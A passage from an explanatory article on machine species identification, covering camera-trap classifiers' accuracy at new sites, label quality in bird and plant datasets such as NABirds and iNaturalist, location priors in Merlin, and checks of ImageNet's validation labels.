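The mix of species differed a lot from camera to camera, so the rocks at one camera can become a cue for the most common species there, as grass did for sheep. The rocks are a stronger cue than grass because they are in exactly the same position in every photo from that camera, but they are absent at a new site.

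Sites differ in camera setup as well as background. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and their height and angle varied. The 22-point rise in error on whole images therefore reflects all of these differences, and the share due to the background is unknown.

More photos from the same places helped little. In a separate set of runs on images cropped to the animal, using all the images from each training site instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Accuracy at new sites also changed little as the number of training sites grew from two to ten, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap between known and new sites to narrow with far more than ten. They also estimated that a classifier needs about 10,000 training images of a species to match, at new sites, the error rate it reaches with 500 at known sites. This estimate is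 rough because the lines they fitted explained only about a quarter of the variation in the data.

### Why cropping helps and the gap remains

Cropping cut the error to less than half of that on whole images, partly because it enlarges the animal. Inception-v3 takes an input 299 pixels wide. If an opossum is 200 pixels wide in a photo 2,048 pixels wide, shrinking the whole photo to fit leaves the opossum only 29 pixels wide. If the program crops the photo to the opossum first, the opossum can fill nearly the whole input. Cropping also removes most of the scenery, which *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) gives as the likely reason that crops did better in its tests.

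More detail helps at every site, so it lowers both error rates without necessarily bringing them closer together. Cropping halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio rose slightly, with errors 2.2 times as common at new sites for whole images and 2.4 times for crops. A crop still includes some ground and leaves around the animal, as well as the local light and the camera's angle. An animal may also pass a new camera in a position that was rare in training. In one failure shown in the paper, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with 84% confidence.

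*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) repeated the test on the same photos with newer tools. Cropping raised accuracy by about 10%, but accuracy was still about 15% lower at new sites than at known ones. The gap is sometimes smaller. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 journal articles, cites a survey that tested classifiers on photos from habitats with a level of disturbance absent from their training photos. Cropping raised their F-score there from 0.27 to 0.73, close to the 0.77 for cropped images overall.

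The 2018 figures for crops are also somewhat higher than they would be in use, because people drew the boxes, whereas in use a program has to find the animal first. Beery's team tested this step separately and found that performance dropped much less at new sites for detectors than for classifiers. With single frames, the detectors' mean average precision was about 77% at known sites and 71% at new ones. With the whole burst, it was about 85% at both. Finding an animal seems to depend less on the place than identifying it does.

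### Splitting the photos by place or by time

If the team had shuffled all the photos and set aside a random half for testing, both halves would have included photos from every camera. The cameras also take bursts of up to five frames, about one per second, so for a test frame from a five-frame burst, there would have been a 94% chance that at least one of the other four was in the training set. The measured error on whole images would have been about 19% or less, and the 41% error would have appeared only after somebody put up a new camera.

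In earlier work, a group of networks had reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of millions of camera-trap images from Tanzania, but according to Beery and colleagues nobody had yet published results for unseen camera sites. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a later study of 47,279 images from Parks Canada. The best network scored 95.6% at the places it had trained on and 68.7% elsewhere, where its error rate was about seven times as high.

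Many studies still don't test whether a system works in new conditions. In Alsini's review, 62% of the articles tested a system beyond its training data, such as on new sites, another dataset or a later period, while 30% used only a random split. The share testing in new conditions has not risen steadily since 2020. Where researchers measured the drop in performance, it ranged from six to nearly seventy points. The largest drop came from moving a vision-language model from African to American photos, which changes the species as well as the scenery. A single author selected the articles, with AI assistance, and left out conference papers, so the percentages may not hold for computer vision as a whole.

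The iWildCam contests made Beery's kind of split a standard test. Their organisers divide the photos by camera location, so the training set has no photos from the test cameras. A version of the data with 182 categories is now a common benchmark for distribution shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), for example, used it to test a method for fine-tuning CLIP without losing accuracy on unfamiliar data, and reported accuracy separately for known and new cameras. Alsini cites a method that used each camera's identity as an additional training signal and raised macro F1 at new locations by a modest 3.1 points. Macro F1 is the average of the F-scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Most of the gain was in rare species.

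Holding out whole cameras is the right test for someone who will put up new cameras. Someone who will leave the cameras in place needs to train on earlier photos and test on later ones, because the vegetation grows and the animals move. Alsini describes a program that detected animals at watering fountains in Texas. It was trained on images from 2017, and when tested on other images from that year, it wrongly reported an animal in 4% of those without one. The rate was 22% on images taken at the same fountains in 2019.

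The number of cameras also limits how precise a test can be. For 20,000 independent photos and an error rate of 41%, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.7 points. But photos from one camera show the same scenery and often the same few animals. If error rates vary between cameras with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test on nine cameras has a margin of about 10 points, however many photos each one takes. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) allows for this by resampling whole cameras where it can. A program draws cameras at random, with repeats, and recalculates the accuracy. It does this 1,000 times to measure how much the result varies. Beery's test had only nine new sites, so the exact size of its gap is uncertain, but later studies leave little doubt that the gap is real.

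### BioCLIP 2 at 546 cameras

In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on cameras that stay in one place. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, contains 546 cameras from LILA BC, a public repository of wildlife images, and each camera's record spans at least six months. They divided each record into periods of 30 days or more. A classifier may train on all the photos up to the end of one period and is then tested on photos from the next.

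The team started with BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on biological data that can name more than 800,000 species. They used it zero-shot, with the common names of the species known at each camera as the categories. They scored it by averaging the accuracy for each species within a period, then averaging those results across periods.

BioCLIP 2 scored above 90% at 161 cameras without labelled photos from any of them, and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Its average over all the cameras was 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. A model can therefore do very well at sites where it never trained for the task, which the 2018 network did not, but its average score is a poor guide to its accuracy at any one camera. Its confidence isn't a reliable guide either. Cameras with higher average confidence tended to have higher accuracy, but many didn't fit the pattern.

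When a model scores poorly on a camera's photos, the obvious remedy is to label some of those photos and fine-tune the model on them. The team tried this on 20 cameras with a wide range of zero-shot scores.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Naive fine-tuning on past photos | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe on past photos | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe on training photos from all periods | 90.4% |

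Naive fine-tuning, meaning ordinary training on all the photos labelled so far, made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

### Few examples, and a different mix next month

A camera trap photographs only the animals that pass it, so common species dominate its images. At a typical StreamTrap camera, the two most common species account for about 4,500 images, or about 71% of the total, while the two rarest have about 49 between them. Ordinary training on such a collection favours the common species because that lowers the penalty fastest, and the network can memorise the few images of the rare ones. According to *WildIng* (2026), a related problem is that models built on CLIP tend to generalise less well after fine-tuning.

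To separate this cause from change over time, Jeon's team also trained a model for each camera on labelled photos from all periods, including future ones. Even then, naive fine-tuning did worse than zero-shot at 214 of the 546 cameras, so change over time can't be the only cause.

The improved recipe has two parts. One is balanced softmax, which multiplies each species' share by its number of training images. The penalty for a photo of species $y$ becomes

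$$-\ln\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_c$ is the score for species $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of training images. Suppose a camera has 900 photos of deer and 10 of bobcats, and the network gives both species the same score. Ordinary softmax gives each 50%, so training can lower the total penalty a lot by raising the deer score for every photo, whatever it shows. With balanced softmax, the counts already give deer 98.9%. Raising the deer score across the board no longer helps, so training has to work on what distinguishes the two animals. When the classifier is in use, the program leaves the counts out, and a photo with equal scores is again a tie.

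The other part is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes BioCLIP 2's weights and trains a small number of extra ones, so the model keeps more of what it learned in its original training. In a separate comparison that used photos from all periods, naive fine-tuning averaged 85.9%. Balanced softmax alone gave 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. Jeon and colleagues don't establish why the two work so much better together.

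The recipe helps mainly where the zero-shot model is weak. In the team's results for the 20 cameras, the ten with the highest zero-shot scores averaged about 86% before and after training, while the other ten rose from 65.8% to 78.5%. At five of the 20, the recipe did worse than no training, so its 82.2% average doesn't justify retraining the model for every camera.

Change over time accounts for at least some of the remaining gap between 82.2% and 90.4%, though the model trained on all periods also had more photos to learn from. The team measures how much the mix of species changes from one period to the next by

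$$\sum_c \left|p_j^c - p_{j+1}^c\right|$$

where $p_j^c$ is species $c$'s share of the images in period $j$, and averages this over all pairs of consecutive periods. If a camera's photos go from 80% deer and 20% coyotes to half of each, the value is 0.6. The maximum is 2, when no species appears in both periods. Two cameras that the paper compares had averages of 0.12 and 0.77. This measure leaves out snow, new leaves and other changes in the background, which also affect the classifier.

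Knowing when to retrain is hard. At eight cameras with more than a year of photos, a model that stopped learning after the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on the later ones, while a model with no local training averaged 76.2%. Longer training raised the average to 84.9%. The team then collected equal numbers of cases in which updating the model would help and in which it would hurt, and tried to tell the two apart using either the model's confidence or the distance between the new photos' feature vectors and the old ones. Both methods were right 47 to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

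### Conditions that make the task easier

The StreamTrap scores depend on favourable conditions, most importantly that the model chooses only among the species expected at each camera. When the team offered all 1,096 categories in the benchmark at ten random cameras, BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. With the improved recipe, accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Much of what the model learns from local training may therefore be which animals live there. A biologist who knows the area can list many of them, but the list will miss a species that has just arrived.

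The test also leaves out the least visible animals. The team kept a photo only if MegaDetector, a widely used program that finds animals without naming the species, detected an animal in it with confidence above 0.8. Many photos of distant, blurred or half-hidden animals won't pass this filter, but people running a real survey still have to process them.

The filter removes many wrong labels. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) found that many LILA BC photos with a species label were empty, because a whole burst gets the same label even if the animal is in only one or two frames. It also found photos labelled with the wrong species, which a detector can't catch.

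The main results exclude species with fewer than ten images in a period. When the team added these species back to the test at the same ten cameras, the zero-shot score fell from 82.5% to 73.1% and the recipe's score fell from 83.7% to 73.4%, so local training brought almost no benefit. The model trained on photos from all periods fell furthest, from 88.3% to 66.8%. Rare animals are often the reason for a survey, and more training on common species may make a model worse at recognising rare ones.

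### SpeciesNet

Google's SpeciesNet uses much broader training data. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report that Google trained it on more than 65 million images to recognise 2,498 categories. MegaDetector finds the animals, and SpeciesNet then names the species of each one or, if it can't identify the species, a broader group. SpeciesNet has been part of Wildlife Insights, an online platform for camera-trap projects, since 2019, and Google released it as open source in 2025.

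Google tested SpeciesNet on whole camera-trap projects that it had kept out of training. SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the images with animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right, so about 78% of the animals got the correct species name. The 94.5% is the precision of only the species names that SpeciesNet gave, so it isn't comparable with StreamTrap's accuracy, which counts every photo and weights all species equally.

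WWF's *Using the power of AI to identify and track species* adds that when SpeciesNet reports an animal, it is right 98.7% of the time. As with the bird detector in the first section, this figure depends on the share of photos that are empty. If half of the test photos showed animals, then at a camera where waving grass sets off the shutter and only 5% of photos show an animal, the same error rates would make SpeciesNet's animal reports right only about 80% of the time.

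*To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind SpeciesNet, reports that cropping raised macro F1 by around 25%, but also that camera-trap classifiers still have trouble with small animals and lose accuracy outside the ecosystems they trained on. An Australian group has since retrained SpeciesNet on local species it lacked, such as the musky rat-kangaroo.

Alsini's review suggests that this sort of adaptation can work well. Researchers fine-tuned a global classifier on 15 species from Australia's Wet Tropics, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.909 in areas kept out of training, compared with 0.964 in familiar ones. That drop is smaller than in most of the studies above, but the classifier only had to cover 15 species. A model trained from scratch on the same species averaged 0.839 and varied a lot between training runs.

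Many ecologists use the species labels on photos to estimate occupancy, the share of sites that a species uses. Alsini cites a comparison of SpeciesNet's unchecked labels with expert labels on about 3.8 million images from 1,227 cameras in three regions. The occupancy estimates from the two sets of labels differed by only 0.03 to 0.07 on average. The larger differences were mostly in rare species and lookalike species.

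Occupancy estimates can be accurate even when a classifier misses many photos of a species, because one correct sighting is enough to show that the species was at a site. A false sighting can distort the estimates more. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of deer as bobcats, independently each time. After 100 photos of deer at a site without bobcats, there is a 63% chance that it has reported at least one bobcat. In another study in the review, occupancy estimates from older classifiers ranged from 33% too low to 166% too high for three desert species.

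Idaho's wildlife agency uses SpeciesNet to sort its images by species before experts make the final review, according to Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*. In the desert study, the software discarded the empty photos and people named the animals in the rest. This cut labour by 97.7%, and the occupancy results matched those from photos that people had reviewed twice.

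## Naming bird and plant species from photographs

Almost anyone can confirm that a photo shows a bird, but far fewer people can tell a song sparrow from a Lincoln's sparrow. Many of the labels described so far came from uploaders or crowd workers, most of whom have never had to learn the difference. Training and testing a species classifier both require labels from people who have learned it.

### Paid workers, birders and experts

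Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, measured how much this knowledge matters. They gave a quiz to paid workers on Mechanical Turk and to unpaid birders recruited through the Facebook page of eBird, a database of bird sightings. The quiz showed ten photos of either sparrows or shorebirds. People picked each bird's name from a list of 37 sparrows or 32 shorebirds, and could browse example photos of every species on the list.

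The birders made between a quarter and half as many mistakes as the paid workers and took about 8 seconds per photo instead of 19. One birder's answer was more accurate than the majority vote of ten workers, which was wrong for more than 30% of the sparrows. The birders had chosen to take a bird quiz, so they were probably better than the average birder, but the same kind of person would volunteer to label photos.

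Voting corrects mistakes that people make independently, but when most people make the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong label more likely to win and look more certain. Suppose 60% of untrained workers mistake a certain Lincoln's sparrow for a song sparrow and the other 40% get it right. One worker is then wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 workers is wrong 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

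The paid workers did as well as volunteers from the birding community at a different task, marking where the bill, eyes and other parts were in each photo, and they were faster. This task requires care but no knowledge of birds.

Ornithologists from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which runs eBird, then checked two collections that researchers had built with paid workers. One of them, CUB-200-2011, has 200 bird categories with about 60 photos each. Its makers had searched Flickr for each species and had the workers filter the results. The ornithologists found 494 wrong labels, about 4.4% of the collection. In 252 cases the bird belonged to none of the 200 categories, and in the other 242 it belonged to a different category in the collection.

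The workers had also rejected, on average, 11.6% of the correct search results for each species, and these tended to be the difficult photos. A classifier's score on CUB-200-2011 is therefore probably somewhat higher than it would be on birders' own photos, which include partly hidden birds.

ImageNet has 59 bird categories, and Van Horn and colleagues list the errors in the training photos of nine. Errors range from 5 in 1,300 photos for ptarmigan to 260 in 1,294 for kite, a bird of prey that is easy to confuse with others. The overall error rate for the nine is 5.4%, or 3.6% without the kites. These nine may not be typical of the other 50, but their rates are far above the 0.3% that ImageNet's own team found when it checked 1,500 test images from all categories. Birds are harder to label than most things in ImageNet, which explains some of the gap. The ImageNet team may also have missed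 some errors, because people checking by hand can find only the mistakes they are able to recognise.

Birders supplied the photos for the NABirds collection, and experts sorted them into 555 categories. The collection contains 48,562 photos of about 400 North American species. There are more categories than species because the experts split a species wherever males, females or young birds look clearly different, which labellers who didn't know birds would have had no reason to do.

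### How much label error a classifier tolerates

Van Horn and colleagues tested how label errors like those in CUB-200-2011 affect a classifier by replacing 5%, 15% or 50% of the labels in NABirds with labels from other photos chosen at random. When they changed only the training labels, 5% or 15% of wrong labels raised the classifier's error by much less than 5 or 15 percentage points. When they changed the test labels as well, even 5% of wrong labels clearly raised its measured error.

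The team also tested the effect of real labelling errors. For 40 species, experts checked every photo from the Flickr searches. The team then trained the same type of classifier on different selections of these photos and tested each version on expert-labelled photos.

| Photos used for training | Number of photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All search results | 6,475 | 78% |
| At least 2 workers' votes | 6,080 | 77% |
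| At least 3 votes | 5,002 | 77% |
| At least 4 votes | 3,410 | 75% |
| At least 5 votes | 1,277 | 68% |
| Photos that experts accepted | 5,257 | 78% |

Nearly one in five of the raw search results showed the wrong thing, but removing them all made no measurable difference. Requiring more votes to keep a photo did harm, because it removed many correct photos along with the wrong ones. In a separate test, halving the training set lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, and using only a quarter of it lowered accuracy to 67.6%.

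The wrong photos for a species probably do little damage if they show many different things. If four in five photos labelled "song sparrow" show one, and the rest show a dozen other things, learning the features of a song sparrow still lowers the training penalty the most. About 81% of the search results were right, compared with the 62% chance that an average Flickr tag was true in the test described earlier, probably because people who type a name as specific as "semipalmated plover" have looked it up.

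This tolerance has limits. The first experiment swapped labels at random, but people often confuse particular species. If uploaders regularly label Lincoln's sparrows as song sparrows, a network will learn to do the same. The 40 randomly chosen species also include fewer lookalikes than a full list of birds, although the team got a similar result with all 200 categories of CUB-200-2011, where 4 to 5% of the labels are wrong.

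The classifiers of 2015 were also weak. The two that the team used in the label-swapping experiment were right about 35% and 74% of the time on all 555 categories of NABirds. Wrong labels raised the error rates of both by roughly the same number of percentage points, so the added errors made up a larger share of the better classifier's mistakes. One extra percentage point barely increases the number of mistakes made by a classifier that is wrong 65% of the time, but it adds a fifth to the mistakes of one that is wrong 5% of the time.

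Wrong labels in a test set make a classifier's score inaccurate, even when the errors are random. If a classifier names 95% of birds correctly and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, it will score about 90%, and a perfect classifier would score only 95%. When the wrong labels follow a pattern, the score can be too high, because a classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes from the training photos is marked correct when it repeats them in the test.

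### Place and date as evidence

Birders rarely identify a bird from its appearance alone, because they also know which species to expect on a given beach in a given week. Cornell's app, Merlin, uses the same information. Van Horn's team trained its first photo classifier on NABirds, and in an early web version the user had to draw a box around the bird and click on its bill, eye and tail (eBird's *Merlin Identification Tool*). The phone version needed no clicks on body parts and began with 650 species. It now covers over 6,900, according to eBird.

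Users tell Merlin where and when they took the photo. eBird's *Automatic photo ID* explains that the app combines the image model's results with how often birders have reported each species in the area. The explanation is only in words, so the calculation below is the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence and may differ from Merlin's.

Let $p_k$ be the share that the image classifier gives to species $k$, and $f_k$ the species' share of the birds that people report at that place and time of year. By Bayes' rule, the probability of species $k$ is

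$$P(k \mid \text{photo, place, date}) = \frac{p_k f_k}{\sum_j p_j f_j}$$

This holds if the classifier's shares are reliable and it trained on equally many photos of each species. If the number of photos varied between species, each $p_k$ first has to be divided by that species' share of the training photos. The local frequency $f_k$ is called a prior because it is the probability one would give species $k$ before seeing the photo.

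The semipalmated plover and the common ringed plover look almost the same, but the semipalmated is common on North American beaches and the common ringed is a rare visitor to most of them. If a bird photographed on one of these beaches looks slightly more like a common ringed plover, but 999 of every 1,000 plovers of these two species reported there are semipalmated, it is probably still a semipalmated plover.

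| | Semipalmated plover | Common ringed plover |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the photo | 20% | 80% |
| Share of local reports | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Product | 0.1998 | 0.0008 |
| Probability | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The prior reverses the answer. On a European beach with the opposite frequencies, the probability that the same photo shows a ringed plover would be 99.97%.

For most users, adding the prior is a great improvement. If the image classifier alone is right about 80% of the time for both species, it will label about 200 of the 999 semipalmated plovers as ringed plovers. The prior removes nearly all of those errors. But when a ringed plover does appear on this beach, the combined system will almost certainly call it a semipalmated plover, while the image classifier alone would have had about an 80% chance of recognising it. Average accuracy rises from 80% to about 99.9%, but recall for the rare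 species falls to nearly zero.

The vagrant will rank first only if its score from the photo alone is above 99.9%. A sharp picture of the feet could produce such a score, since the semipalmated plover has more webbing between its toes. But the score must also be trustworthy at that extreme, and classifiers' scores often aren't. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a 2019 forum post about the wildlife site's classifier, a member of iNaturalist's staff writes that its scores run from 0 to 1 but shouldn't be read as probabilities, and that the site hides them because users would be tempted to read them that way.

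Merlin lets the user turn the prior off. Anyone who gets poor suggestions can answer "I Don't Know" when the app asks for the place and date, and it will then search without using them to narrow the list. A birder who already suspects a vagrant needs this option, but someone who accepts the first suggestion won't use it. Turning off the prior also doesn't make the bird more likely to be rare. In the example, with the prior off, the app would answer "ringed plover" with 80% confidence, and at this beach 249 of 250 such answers would be wrong.

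The local frequencies come from sightings recorded wherever birders happen to go. Berg, Liu and colleagues (2014) estimated them for *Birdsnap*, an earlier bird-naming system, from sightings at irregular and biased locations, and found that they still improved recognition significantly. In 2019, iNaturalist used a cruder method. It took the classifier's top suggestions, found the smallest group that contained them all, such as the dog family, and looked up which members of that group people had recorded within 100 km. This moved common local species up the list and could add species that the classifier had never learned.

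This raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. But 100 km can span several habitats, and one user commenting on the post complained that, for desert photos, the site often suggested plants that could never grow in a desert.

### What "research grade" means

iNaturalist also has its own way of producing labels. Anyone can post a photo of an organism, and anyone can suggest a name for it. An observation becomes "Research Grade" when it meets the conditions in iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*. It needs a date, coordinates, and a photo or sound recording. The organism has to be wild. And more than two thirds of the people who have suggested a name must agree on the species. (There is an exception for observations that the community considers impossible to identify any further, which can qualify with a broader name.)

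At least two people have to identify the photo, one of whom can be the person who posted it, and more than two thirds of them have to agree. If one person out of three disagrees, the name has to wait until a fourth sides with the majority. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that nobody has to qualify as an identifier and experts get no extra weight. iNaturalist passes Research Grade records with suitable licences to GBIF, a global database that many biologists use.

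In January 2024, iNaturalist drew a random sample of 1,000 observations, of which 534 were Research Grade, and asked experienced users to check them. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports that 95% of the Research Grade names were correct, 2% were wrong and 3% were uncertain. Of the 13 wrongly named observations, eight showed a different species or group from the one named, three had a more precise name than the photo justified, and two combined photos of different organisms.

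In the next experiment, reported in February (iNaturalist, 2024), accuracy was 97% for Research Grade observations and 79% for those not yet agreed on. Accuracy was 95% in each of two larger experiments, which had 10,000 observations each. By May, the four experiments had covered 22,000 observations, 12,464 of them Research Grade. Callaghan and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which 1% of Research Grade names were wrong and 8% were uncertain. Accuracy in that experiment was therefore between 91% and 99%, depending on how many of the uncertain names were right.

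These are good results for a system that anyone can join, but they are averages weighted towards what people like to photograph. In the first sample, the median species had more than 16,000 observations on the site, and species recorded that often are usually easy to name. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) reports that even after 22,000 observations, the samples of rare species were too small for a confident estimate. In a forum thread about the sixth experiment, *Accuracy Experiment*, a user noted from the published charts that accuracy was lowest for species and groups with 100 observations or fewer and highest for those with more than 100,000.

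The checkers are also a weak point because, as iNaturalist explains, the method treats their answers as the truth. Checkers qualified for a species in the first experiment if, at least three times, they had been the first to suggest an identification of it that the community later accepted. They were therefore chosen partly for their agreement with the community whose identifications they were checking. The staff member who reported the results accepted that a user could reach three by luck or by following the site's automatic suggestions.

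The checkers could also see the names that others had already given. In a 2017 test, the experts worked without seeing them, and about 85% of species names with community support turned out to be right, with 91% for birds and 65% for insects. The two tests differed in too many ways to show how much of the ten-point difference from 2024 came from checkers agreeing with the names they saw. The 2017 test was rather improvised, and one participant said that hiding the earlier names had also hidden the comments, so he sometimes couldn't tell which of several plants in a photo he was supposed to name.

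### Labels that the classifier helped to write

Agreement between two people on a name is strong evidence only if each reached it separately. iNaturalist's classifier suggests names to people identifying a photo. If it suggests the wrong sparrow, the person who posted the photo and the next person to identify it may both accept the name, and the observation would then be Research Grade.

Suppose that each of two people working alone confuses a pair of sparrows 10% of the time. They will agree on the wrong name for 1% of the photos and on the right one for 81%, so 1.2% of the agreed names are wrong. Now suppose that both see the suggestion of a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time, and that each of them accepts it without further thought in half of the cases. They will agree on the wrong name for 6.25% of the photos and on the right one for 76.25%. The share of wrong names among the agreed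 ones rises to 7.6%, more than six times as high, and the agreement looks just as convincing as before. (Even people working alone tend to go wrong on the same blurred photos, so the first figure is too low, but copying makes the problem worse.)

Wrong names on iNaturalist can end up in its classifier's training data, because the site trains the classifier on its own observations. The version released in January covers more than 110,000 species and other groups. A blog post by loarie (2026) estimates its accuracy on random Research Grade observations that it had not trained on. Keeping those photos out of training prevents the classifier from memorising them, but it doesn't help if an earlier version supplied some of their names. If people copied a mistake from that version and the new one repeats it, the test counts the answer as correct.

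How often this happens is unknown, and suggestions can also improve labels. Merlin's image model now checks every photo that birders upload to eBird and flags possible misidentifications (eBird). These warnings can catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed for years. In the discussion of the 2017 test, a specialist in South African proteas wrote that an existing name made him want to check it. Experts may well react this way, but beginners with no opinion of their own have little to check the name against.

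eBird faces the same question about its sound recogniser, which is a separate part of Merlin. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* reports that the eBird team is looking into whether the app adds bias to the database or removes it. Reports of some species have gone up, and at least part of the increase may be birds that people used to miss. For photos, the risk is greatest with the plovers on the beach. If Merlin calls a vagrant by the common species' name and the birder reports it under that name, the database will make the vagrant look even rarer next time.

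Researchers who need independent labels can hide the automatic suggestions. In *Extracting secondary data from citizen science images reveals host flower preferences*, a study of which flowers a Mexican wasp visits, the plant-identification service Pl@ntNet named the flowers in iNaturalist photos of the wasp. Two botanists then named them without seeing its answers. iNaturalist could measure how much of the agreement between its users comes from copying with a test that a user proposed after the first accuracy experiment. Half of the checkers would see the earlier names and automatic suggestions for photos of difficult species, the other half would check the same photos without them, and the two groups' results would be compared.

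### Flowers on Flickr

Most Flickr photos, unlike those on iNaturalist, come from people who aren't trying to record wildlife. *AI Naturalists Might Hold the Key to Unlocking Biodiversity Data* tested whether ecologists could use them anyway. The team ran Pl@ntNet on over 60,000 Flickr photos with coordinates and the tag "flower" from London and the Peak District, a rural area in northern England. A botanist on the team then checked a random sample of 1,000 photos from London and 100 from the Peak District, about 1.8% of the total.

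For each photo, the botanist first recorded whether a real plant was the main subject, whether there was only one species, and whether anyone could identify it from the picture. He then judged whether Pl@ntNet had the right family, genus and species. This order is sensible because uploaders choose the "flower" tag and can apply it to a flower printed on a dress, which a classifier can't identify to species. Unlike the botanists in the wasp study, he could see Pl@ntNet's answer while he judged the photo, so he may have accepted some plausible names that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

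Pl@ntNet did best on photos of a single native species growing wild, but many of the photos in this collection showed garden plants. Gardeners grow varieties bred to look unlike the wild plant, as well as species from all over the world, so there are more possible answers and fewer typical examples. An accuracy figure from wild plants would therefore have overstated how well Pl@ntNet did on these photos.

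*Plant image identification application demonstrates high accuracy in Northern Europe*, a 2021 study, tested a plant classifier, the app Flora Incognita, under better conditions. The app correctly identified the species of 85.3% of plants in the field. It did equally well on single images from a database, but the people who maintained that database had chosen photos that experts could identify, which nobody does on Flickr.

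A correct name may also be useless to an ecologist, because a photograph of a tulip in a London flowerbed doesn't show where tulips grow wild. iNaturalist asks users to mark cultivated plants, which then can't become Research Grade. If there are at least ten other observations of the same species or genus in the area, and users have marked 80% or more of them as not wild, the site automatically adds a vote to mark the new one as not wild too. Flickr has no such label, so the classifier or a botanist would have to work out from the picture whether somebody planted the flower.

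### With and without a list of names

General chat models can also name species, but their scores depend on the form of the question, as in the ImageNet tests in the first section. A model that recognises flycatchers but can't tell them apart will always pick "great crested flycatcher" correctly from a list with a mallard, a barn owl and a grey heron. If the other three options are also flycatchers, it will be right 25% of the time. If there are no options, it has to produce the name itself, and whether "a flycatcher" counts as correct depends on the marking rule.

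*Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier tests because higher multiple-choice accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better recognition in open-ended use. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) includes some questions that supply a list of species to choose from and others that ask for the name directly.

General models have had trouble even when given a list of names to choose from. The 2025 paper notes that they did worse than CLIP models, which only compare images with texts, on FOCI, an earlier multiple-choice test of fine-grained categories. It attributes this to poor alignment between the image network and the language model. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes most general models as an image network and a language model joined by a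 small connecting network. The image network may detect the difference between two warblers even if the language model can't name them correctly. FOCI tested older models, so its result is weak evidence about the newest ones.

Specialist models also depend on the list of candidate species. In the camera-trap tests, BioCLIP 2 lost more than half of its accuracy when it had to choose among all the species in the benchmark instead of those known at each camera. A short local list works like the most extreme form of Merlin's prior. It gives every unlisted species a frequency of zero, so the model can't name a species that is new to the area, however clear the photo is.

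A classifier can also give a broader name when it can't identify the species reliably. On iNaturalist in 2019, the top species suggestion was right 60 to 80% of the time, depending on how accuracy was defined. The site sometimes also suggests a genus or other broader group, marked "pretty sure", and these suggestions were right about 95% of the time. For the bird on the fence, "a sparrow" is a less interesting answer than "Lincoln's sparrow", but a birder can look up the possible species and decide.

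## Checking and rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet's own team found almost no wrong labels, but ornithologists who checked nine of its bird categories found errors in the labels of about 5% of the photos. Birds are among ImageNet's better-labelled animals. Since 2019, several groups have checked the 50,000 validation photos, relabelled them or collected new ones to replace them.

### A label that came before anyone looked

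The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet and searched the web for photos of each, so every photo had its label before a person saw it. A photo found by searching for "whippet dog" could only enter the collection as a whippet. Workers had a definition and a Wikipedia link to go by, and only had to say whether the photo contained a whippet.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) call this a somewhat leading question in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. The workers didn't know what the other 999 categories were. Someone asked whether a small terrier is a Norfolk terrier has no reason to think of the other 23 terrier breeds on ImageNet's list, and may not be able to tell them apart.

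To measure how often workers accept other names, Tsipras and colleagues took ten validation photos from each category, 10,000 in all. They collected about 14 possible names for each photo, from the original label and the top five answers of ten classifiers, and asked new workers the original question about each name. A name's selection frequency is the share of workers who say it fits the photo. For nearly 40% of the photos, another name had a selection frequency at least as high as the ImageNet label's. Some of those names were correct because the photo showed two objects, but workers often accepted as many as ten names for a photo in which they saw only one.

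Other workers then saw the most popular names for a photo side by side and chose one for each object. They picked far fewer names for the main object, so the form of the earlier question had caused much of the confusion. Their name for the main object matched the ImageNet label in only about 80% of the photos. The labels on the other 20% aren't necessarily wrong, because these workers were no better than the original workers at telling terriers apart.

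If workers seldom reject a plausible wrong name, the quality of the labels depends mostly on the search engines. The search engines probably returned overlapping results for some pairs of categories. ImageNet has both "rifle" and "assault rifle", and both "laptop" and "notebook", for which the workers also got overlapping Wikipedia links. On the worst pairs, the best classifiers were right less than 40% of the time and did little better than chance at telling the two categories apart.

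### Photos with several right answers

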